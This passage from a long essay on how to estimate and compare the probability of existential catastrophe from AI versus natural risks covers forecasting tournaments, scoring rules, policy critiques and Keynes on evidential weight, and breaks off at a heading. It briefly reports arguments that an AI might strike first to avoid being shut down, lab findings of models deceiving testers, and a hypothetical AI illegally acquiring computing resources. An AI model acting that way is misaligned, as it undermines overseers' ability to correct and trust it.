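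The superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but less likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. They put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons, while AI experts put it at 12% for AI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards total only about 0.47%. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but a gap this large is a reason not to read much into the second digit of their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI.

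### Why argument did not settle it

The institute had hoped that debate would bring the groups together. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Over the tournament, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger was wary of crediting even this narrowing to persuasion, because news about AI safety during those months could have reassured people.

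Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalled experts who based a forecast on Ord's book, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a participant wrote that one pandemic question had taken about 90 minutes and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Comments there also report that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. According to the comments, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The 3% estimate therefore comes from AI experts who were willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction, and they may worry more than their colleagues.

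The written reasons, which Hadshar summarises, were mostly arguments about how events might unfold. Sceptics doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and argued that killing everyone would be very hard because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach. Worried forecasters listed possible weapons and argued that an AI might act first to prevent humans from shutting it down. The point about remote places is relevant to extinction but much less relevant to a permanent loss of human control, so a person could accept it, agree with the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction, and still put existential risk from AI much higher.

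The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Someone's AI estimate may therefore partly reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. For nuclear weapons and pathogens, researchers can at least test such a belief against past wars and outbreaks.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out whether more time would bring their views closer. In its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Karger said that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other's arguments well, but hardly converged. They also looked for questions about events before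 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Karger put the initial gap at about 25 percentage points, and even the best of these questions was expected to narrow it by only about one point.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause either human extinction or the loss of at least half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when the danger will come. At Ord's natural rate, the risk of an existential catastrophe from nature over a thousand years is about 0.1%. Even the sceptics therefore expect AI to be far more dangerous than asteroids and volcanoes in the long run.

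The tournament's closing questionnaire supports the same conclusion. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and to 3% when the deadline for extinction was also extended to 2200. AI experts' medians for the same three questions were 2%, 6% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' on the first question, but only a little more than twice theirs on the third.

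Despite the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters' final allocations put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined distributing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, a judgement that depends on existing budgets as much as on probability.

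### The same question as a percentage and as odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fall between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'.

In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute changed the format. It first showed them examples of known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then had them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

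| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change affected the answers. Later work suggests that the examples did. When the institute removed the lowest ones from the list, Karger said, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the outcome was as unlikely as anything listed. If so, neither the 2% nor the 1 in 30 million measures what they believed.

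The odds format used for the second set of answers pushed people's estimates too low. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 is less than 1 in a billion per year. For that to be right, humans would need to be about 2,000 times as safe as a mammal species at the highest estimated background extinction rate, even before counting human-made risks. Natural extinction rates can't show whether the percentage format pushed estimates too high, because most of the 5% presumably came from human-made risks.

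Experts have usually thought about these questions before, so the format may affect their answers less. But Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and an effect this large could still matter if it were a thousand times smaller. The briefing material for the tournament's AI question also gave examples, listing seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5% and only one below 1%. Forecasters who read that list may have considered 3% a moderate answer.

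The effect matters for tables that combine natural and AI risks, because authors often state natural risks as odds and AI risks as percentages. People may react quite differently to the two formats. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Questionnaires that offer ranges can fail to distinguish between low estimates. A lowest range of "under 5%" contains the AI experts' median, the superforecasters' median and the risk from asteroids.

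Research on low probabilities could improve the questions. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, is leading an experiment on events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from bee stings or lightning. Karger said that after a few hundred people had answered, some ways of asking already seemed to give more accurate results than others.

### Whether near-term accuracy identifies the better forecasters

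The Forecasting Research Institute included many short-range questions in the tournament so that it could later check which forecasters had been right and whether they worried more or less about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute analyses them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

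Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The next table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. The first three rows cover results on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the last covers a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
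|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four errors all reflect the same surge in language models, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent mistakes. On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect too little change can't explain the errors on both AI and climate technology.

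Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than the public sample, but the typical individual did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

Accuracy on these questions had practically no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the results so far are little help in judging whose long-run estimates deserve trust, partly because people with opposite views of extinction had made similar short-range forecasts. Those most worried about AI gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial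 general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The errors about AI progress still affect the risk estimates. Based on the group's own conditional answers, a superforecaster who now expects general intelligence well before 2070 should raise their estimate from about 0.2% towards 1%. That would be a large increase, but still well below the 6% that AI experts gave under the same assumption. The remaining disagreement is about what such systems would do, which test scores don't resolve.

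### How many forecasts it takes to expose a floor

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record would not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports that probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance.

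Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% earns −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below G's floor, ε, which is 0.01 here. F's average advantage on such an event is

p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

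Narayanan and Kapoor assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only 1% of events then fall below the floor, and averaging the formula over all events gives an advantage of about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Luck has a much larger effect on scores. They put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For this to shrink to the size of ε², N must be about 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the advantage is on the order of ε³ and N is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Both values of N are order-of-magnitude estimates. If the constants are kept for the logarithmic score, N must be roughly 2 billion for 95% confidence that F comes out ahead.

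The result assumes that F and G forecast different events, so most of the luck in their scores comes from ordinary questions on which they would have given identical answers. If they forecast the same events, those questions cancel out, only the ones below 1% matter, and the same calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts. If an organiser picks only events whose true probability is below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. If the true probabilities are practically zero, nobody needs to compare scores. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, none of which happens, was either wrong or lucky, because at 1% each there was a 95% chance that at least one would happen.

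Forecasters' current records contain too few rare events to reveal this kind of exaggeration, but questions like Atanasov's about lightning and bee stings could reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call it "simply empirically undetectable".

Their argument still rules out the common defence of AI estimates that cites forecasters' good scores on elections and economic data. Those scores do not show that a forecaster can tell 1% from one in a million, and the tournament's 172 questions were far too few to show it for anyone. A good score on bee stings would show that skill for bee stings, where forecasters can reason from familiar causes of death. Whether the skill would carry over to AI again depends on whether the two risks belong in the same reference class.

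The thought experiment also does not show that anyone exaggerates AI risk in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor give a separate reason to expect exaggeration. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean high. But some of this leaning is correct. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%, because that is their actual credence. It looks close to the alarming end of the range only because the one-in-a-million possibility adds almost nothing to the average.

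## The dispute over whether the two can share one scale

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasters' track records are part of a broader argument that governments should not base policy on any published probability of an AI catastrophe. Their critics reply that a number is still the clearest way to state a belief, however weak the evidence. Both sides accept that asteroid estimates have better support than AI estimates.

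### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to past cases, as an insurer does to estimate a driver's risk of an accident. The second is to calculate the answer from a theory that both people trust. In one story, for example, Sherlock Holmes can give exact odds of catching a suspect because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and only its location is unknown. The third is to rely on judgement, which lets the forecaster give a number without showing how they reached it.

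Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid risk as a rare case where both observation and theory support an estimate. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the energy of an impact to the damage it would do. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and there is no accepted theory of either. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In their view, estimates of AI risk therefore rest only on judgement.

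The asteroid exception covers only part of Ord's asteroid estimate. Counts and physics support the rate of impacts, but not the chance that survivors would never rebuild, which Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for this must guess. They say this about AI, but it applies to asteroids too, because any correction for a flawed argument depends on assumed values. The asteroid figure therefore combines a well-supported rate with some judgement, whereas the AI figure depends on judgement at every step.

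### Why the objection is about policy

Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to AI forecasts in academic research or private decisions. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't have to justify them, because people can ignore them. But they argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that if it acts on a forecast, the forecaster must supply the justification. For example, if a government banned the open release of AI models, the companies and users who would lose by it could reasonably ask why they should give up a present benefit because of someone's guess.

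Some sceptics go further and hold that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so nobody can properly assign one to an AI catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, records this view. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it. They say their own objection is empirical and that better evidence could in principle answer it.

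They draw support from *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018), which separates the probability of a claim from how confident an analyst can be in that probability. An estimate that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning may come from a rigorous study of a close race or from an analyst who knows nothing about it. In standard decision theory, the difference has no direct effect on the best choice. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it still matters ethically, because many people think a government should not cause harm without solid evidence.

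One of their examples concerns a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that the site was surely part of a weapons programme. But his analysts had found no other parts of the programme, such as a fuel reprocessing plant, so he offered the judgement with only low confidence. Despite the high probability, Bush decided not to strike, because his policy allowed a pre-emptive attack only against an imminent threat.

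This reasoning requires stronger evidence for some policies than for others. A telescope survey costs money but restricts nobody, so a government could fund one on fairly weak evidence, and could fund AI safety research on the same basis. A ban on open models would need stronger evidence. The objection is therefore compatible with listing AI and asteroids in the same table, and even with using the table to divide a research budget. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably resist using it that way, since they say that officials who believe there is even a 1% risk to billions of lives will feel driven to drastic measures, such as stopping AI development.

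### Alexander's three coins

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He asks for the chance of heads in three cases:

- a fair coin;
- a coin that is probably biased, though nobody knows which way;
- an unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes someone has divided into two groups and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails".

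The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows much more about the first case than the third. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and need not also indicate how much anyone knows. Ordinary language works the same way, since he would answer "no" whether asked if vaccines cause autism or if drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of good studies support the first answer, while the second rests only on nobody ever having proposed the link. Anyone who also wants to know how much evidence he has "can ask".

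He also thinks banning numbers would make people harder to understand. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25% chance, but the word "unlikely" could describe both. He agrees that people should hold AI estimates more lightly than weather forecasts, but says a lightly held opinion is still best stated as a probability.

The same number can be the right answer in all three coin cases for a single toss, but the cases stop being equivalent when the tosses are repeated. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the second coin, if every possible bias of the second coin is equally likely. Someone who knows only that each coin has a 50% chance of heads can't work out either figure. A risk that continues for many centuries raises the same problem, because a well-measured rate and a guess can agree for one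 century but differ greatly over a hundred centuries.

Alexander's rule for complete ignorance is weaker. He writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But that person would know equally little about whether AI will leave everyone alive and permanently powerless. If both outcomes got 50%, there would be no probability left for a good one. The 50% comes from dividing the possibilities into two, and a different division gives a different number. This matters little in practice because, as Alexander adds, people do know relevant things, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

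### Whether readers of a table ask

Alexander's reply is convincing as an answer to people who say that such probabilities are meaningless, but less so as a defence of printed tables. A listener can ask how much evidence supports a number. A reader of Ord's book can find the reasons for the numbers in his table, but people copy the table without the rest of the book. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reprints it and acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about the numbers. It then treats them as at least qualitatively correct and draws a pattern from them, in which natural causes are least likely and future technologies most likely. That pattern may well be right, but it compares rows supported by very different evidence, and the table doesn't show the difference.

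Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested what readers assume when they aren't told how good the evidence is. In two randomised experiments, they showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions labelled the evidence high quality, some labelled it low quality, and some had no label. In the first experiment, people who saw the "low" label rated the information's trustworthiness at 4.11 on a seven-point scale, against 4.74 for those who saw "high". People who saw no label responded much like those who saw "high", and the small differences were not statistically significant.

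If readers treat risk tables the same way, they will trust the AI row more than its evidence justifies, though nobody has shown that they do. The experiments dealt with eye protection, an unfamiliar topic on which most people had little reason to doubt the graphic. Many readers already have opinions about AI and may discount the figure without being told to. Still, the experiments suggest that tables should not rely on readers to ask how good the evidence is. Describing the evidence beside each row, or giving a range instead of a single number, would help readers judge it.

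*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts should convey how sound their knowledge is, because it has little practical value to people who don't know that. Alexander leaves it to the listener to find out. For a table that thousands of people will see out of context, it seems much easier for one author to add a column showing how sound each estimate is than for every reader to investigate.

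### A safe record that fits both theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, one that would apply even to a perfectly rational forecaster with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give it nearly the same value on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because astronomers who start with different opinions will converge as they collect observations. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because the evidence so far fits optimistic and pessimistic theories equally well.

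Bayes' rule shows how this works. A person's odds between two theories after seeing some evidence are

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that under a "doomed" theory, AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in the rest of this century, and under a "safe" theory the chance is 0.1%. A worried person gives odds of nine to one in favour of the doomed theory, and a sceptic gives nine to one against. Averaging over the two theories, the worried person's overall estimate is 45% and the sceptic's is 5.1%.

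No AI catastrophe has happened yet. This was practically certain under the safe theory, and it might still have had a 98% chance under the doomed theory, because the danger comes from systems that nobody has built. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.98, so this evidence barely changes either person's estimate. The table compares it with stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio (doomed to safe) | Worried person's estimate | Sceptic's estimate |
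|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 45.0% | 5.1% |
| No catastrophe so far | 0.98 | 44.9% | 5.0% |
| A result twice as likely if doomed | 2 | 47.4% | 9.2% |
| A result 1,000 times as likely if doomed | 1,000 | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| A result 1,000 times as likely if safe | 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in either direction would nearly end the disagreement. Astronomers get far larger ratios. When the Webb telescope measured asteroid 2024 YR4 in February 2026, the new position was about 28 standard errors from any path that would hit the Moon. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio against an impact has about 170 digits. The normal distribution isn't reliable that far out, but even a tiny fraction of that ratio would outweigh any reasonable starting opinion.

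The essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter, but this is true only of some theories that predict doom. If the danger begins when systems pass a certain level of ability, safe years below that level provide no evidence about what happens above it. But if AI carries a 10% risk every decade for as long as it exists, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 38,000, so such a record would all but refute the theory. Evidence can therefore show that a forecaster who states a period and a rate is probably wrong, though perhaps too late to help anyone. If the forecast is a single 50% danger before 2100, reaching 2100 safely would only halve the odds that the forecast was right.

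The essay also explains why people start with such different probabilities. It uses a rule from algorithmic information theory that gives a theory a higher starting probability if a shorter computer program can express it, with each extra bit halving the probability. The program's length depends on the programming language, which here represents a person's basic concepts. For someone who thinks in terms of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, a disaster takes few words to describe and a safe outcome needs a long explanation. For someone who thinks in terms of institutions that adapt to new technology, the reverse is true. A difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The length of the program needed to translate one language into the other limits how far apart the two starting probabilities can be, so the essay doesn't imply that every number is equally good.

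The essay also discusses how to define the event. Nobody can confirm within a limited time that humanity has permanently lost its potential, because a recovery might always come later. People therefore have to choose a cut-off, and those who choose different ones are estimating different things. This difficulty applies to natural risks as well as AI, because Ord's asteroid and volcano estimates use the same definition. Extinction is easier to check, and it is equally well defined for both kinds of risk.

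### Whether tests and incidents can tell the theories apart

People know much more about AI than that it has not yet caused a catastrophe. Researchers test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and companies report incidents. The theories might predict different test results and incidents even if they all fit the absence of a catastrophe so far.

According to the essay on non-canonical probabilities, the difficulty is that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. It imagines a company releasing a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One observer concludes that AI abilities are outrunning human control, and raises the risk estimate. Another expects the scare to push governments into regulating AI while there is still time, and lowers it. If each treats the event as evidence of strength two, the worried person in the example above goes from 45% to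 47% and the sceptic from 5.1% to 2.7%, so the same fact moves them further apart. The essay compares the gap between two such observers to a random walk. If 45% of results widen the gap and 55% narrow it by the same amount, narrowing it by one step takes ten results on average.

But two people can use different likelihood ratios for the same event only if their theories assign it different probabilities. If they had written down and agreed on how likely the release was under each theory beforehand, the result would have moved both their estimates in the same direction. The essay recommends a similar approach, in which opponents agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing resources illegally and without instructions, and on which way it should move their estimates.

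The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a version of this with its sceptical and concerned participants, but even the best question they found about events before 2030 was expected to close very little of the gap between them. This suggests that the two groups can agree on tests, but that none of the near-term ones is very informative. It doesn't rule out better questions about more capable systems.

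Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts that laboratory findings are testable but doubts that they can be used to estimate a probability of extinction. Researchers can show that a model deceives its testers under certain conditions, or that training it on one narrow task makes it misbehave on others. In the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could put hospital admissions into a model and compare its predictions with the deaths that followed, but no equivalent model connects deception in a laboratory with human extinction.

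Some arguments proceed step by step, though, and test results can change the estimates for individual steps. Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. If experiments convinced him to raise this to 80%, his overall risk estimate would double from about 5% to about 10%. The experiments would not change his 40% for the step from enormous damage to a complete loss of human power, which would still be a judgement. Evaluations therefore distinguish between theories about how AI systems behave much better than between theories about what that behaviour would lead to.

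Cosmos Institute proposes that a probability is useful if observations can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the error. By this test, the estimate for a civilisation-ending impact also needs indirect support, because nobody will see enough such impacts to check it. People trust it because its inputs can be corrected. Some inputs to an AI estimate can be corrected too, but there are fewer of them and they have less influence on the result.

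Agreement between estimates does not replace such corrections. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of the AI systems' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the human researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The systems agreed much more closely, but they have no evidence about future AI that the researchers lack. When the systems reasoned more, their answers hardly changed and they became slightly less certain.

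### The Challenger comparison

Price (2023), a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people already make serious decisions with probabilities of this kind. Price compares the warnings about AI with those before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when rubber seals in the booster rockets failed after a freezing night and all seven crew members died. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had foreseen the danger six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first but then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

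The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while the engineers he asked put it at about 1 in 100. Neither group had data from a large trial. Price accepts that the engineers had firmer evidence than anyone has about future AI, but he calls the difference "one of degree". Risk managers often have to turn experts' qualitative opinions into rough and disputed probabilities, because they have to choose between options that include doing nothing.

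The comparison works well as a reply to people who demand a frequency before they will listen. A manager who ignored the engineers on the night before the launch because they had no statistics on launches in freezing weather would have made a terrible mistake. But the shuttle case differs greatly from AI risk. As Price points out, the engineers had designed the system that worried them, and they could examine seals from earlier flights. The shuttle also flew repeatedly, so flights could test the two estimates. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 flights is 22%, while at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 it is 0.025%. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' figure by almost 900 to one. Extinction from AI could not settle the argument over its probability in this way, because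 nobody would be left to learn from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". They imagine a range that begins with coin tosses and car accidents, where the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are further along, and extinction from AI is well beyond those. Price and his opponents thus agree about the kind of evidence involved but dispute whether a government should act on evidence so far along that range.

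Each side places the burden of proof on the other. Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people can ignore it. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants society to treat warnings about AI as an emergency room treats chest pain. Narayanan and Kapoor reason more like a court. They hold that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions must defend those estimates against any charge of exaggeration. Which rule applies depends on whether it would be worse to restrict AI unnecessarily or to leave a real danger alone, and that can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

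Price's principle also gives little help with comparing risks. He suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Every risk in Ord's table except stellar explosions exceeds that limit. A government following the principle would take asteroids, volcanoes and AI seriously, but it still wouldn't know how to divide its money between them.

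### When doubt also undermines low estimates

If estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they could be too low as easily as too high. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They had written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepted their advice to choose policies that would do some good even if the danger is negligible, but said the policies should also do good if the danger is high.

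His objection is partly right. Someone can know that a measure makes things worse without knowing how bad they were, just as a doctor can know that smoking harms a patient without knowing the patient's exact risk of cancer. But the doctor has studies of many smokers, while a claim that restrictions would raise AI risk relies on an argument about companies and governments, the kind of support Narayanan and Kapoor reject in other people's forecasts. They also comment that Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for an optimist, which hints at a number of their own, roughly 0.015%.

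Alexander makes a related criticism of the economist Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the results of such a radical technology, that existential risk is one distant possibility among many, and that people should go ahead. Alexander replies that having no idea what will happen is not a reason to believe it will probably be fine. He imagines a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things it might do, only one of which is to kill everyone, but it would be absurd to conclude that the danger is 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

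Ignorance doesn't support a high estimate either. Alexander gave his own estimate as 33% in that article and 20% in his later defence of probabilities, and in both he says that a number has to come from arguments. Humanity's long survival sets an upper limit on the rates in the natural rows, but not on the estimate in the AI row.

### Estimates that change what people do

Unlike the rate at which asteroids approach the Earth, the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what is published about it, because the people who build AI systems may build them differently after reading an estimate.

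A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that the two numbers are hard to compare because AI risk has no natural starting point. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an impact as if nobody would try to prevent it, and a government can use that figure to decide whether a deflection mission is worth the cost. If the astronomer assumed that the mission would succeed, the risk would be near zero and the mission would look unnecessary. With AI, if people did nothing, there would be no AI and no risk. Assuming only that nobody works on safety doesn't help much, because companies want products that follow instructions and would do some of that work anyway.

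Estimates of AI risk differ in how they treat human intervention, often without making this explicit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating such a probability and that each person's figure includes a view of how well governments will cope. Two people who agree completely about the technology may therefore give different numbers because one has more faith in regulators. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey at Harvard University that adapted a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which changed the question from what will happen to what would happen if nobody intervened. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added word can explain only part of this difference, because the audience had chosen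 to attend an event about AI risk and had to pick from ranges.

Publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose that AI carries a 20% risk if governments do nothing and a 5% risk if they act, and that they will act only if the published figure is 10% or more. Publishing 20% would lead governments to act, which would reduce the risk to 5%, while publishing 5% would leave the risk at 20%. No single published figure would be correct. Experts can avoid the problem by publishing both numbers with the policy each assumes, and governments could then see that acting would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly calls for anyone who gives an extinction probability to state the period, the outcome, the evidence and the assumptions about how people will use AI.

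Conditional estimates of AI risk are still possible, though harder to make, so the commenter went too far in concluding that the dependence on human choices makes probabilities useless. Human choices also affect some of the natural risks. Food reserves would not stop a supereruption, but they could determine whether civilisation survives one, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes also depends on assumptions about how people will prepare and respond. However, human choices affect only the consequences of an eruption, while for AI they also affect whether the dangerous event happens.

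## Imprecise probabilities and the weight of evidence

Ord's table gives a probability for each danger but doesn't show how much evidence he had for it. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that the amount of evidence is separate from the probability in "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Philosophers still disagree about how to express the amount of evidence. Some replace the single probability with a range, while others keep the single probability and ask how much new evidence would change it.

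### Keynes on weight

For Keynes, the probability of a claim depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because it gives "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". A claim and its denial therefore have the same weight, even if one is almost certain and the other almost impossible.

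His example uses two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other contains the two colours in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the weight of evidence is greater for the urn whose contents are known.

Keynes did not think that people could usually measure the weight of evidence. They can compare the weight of two bodies of evidence if both concern the same claim and one includes everything in the other and more. For example, when the Webb telescope observed asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers added new positions to those they already had, so the weight increased. But neither the evidence about supereruptions nor the evidence about AI includes the other, and Keynes thought that comparison would often be impossible in such cases. Most people would still say that the eruption estimate is better supported, and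 they are probably right. But they seem to mean that the geological record bears more directly on the question, which is not quite the same as there being more evidence.

He also warned against treating a small margin of error as proof of great weight, although the two usually go together. Suppose a quantity could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and new evidence rules out 2, 3 and 4. The analyst now knows more, yet the standard deviation has grown from 1.4 to 2. Research that ruled out every moderate level of AI risk would likewise add knowledge while increasing the margin of error.

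Keynes was not sure that the weight of evidence mattered in practice. He found it plausible that people should consider weight when deciding what to do, but had trouble thinking of a clear example. He also saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act.

### Ellsberg's urn

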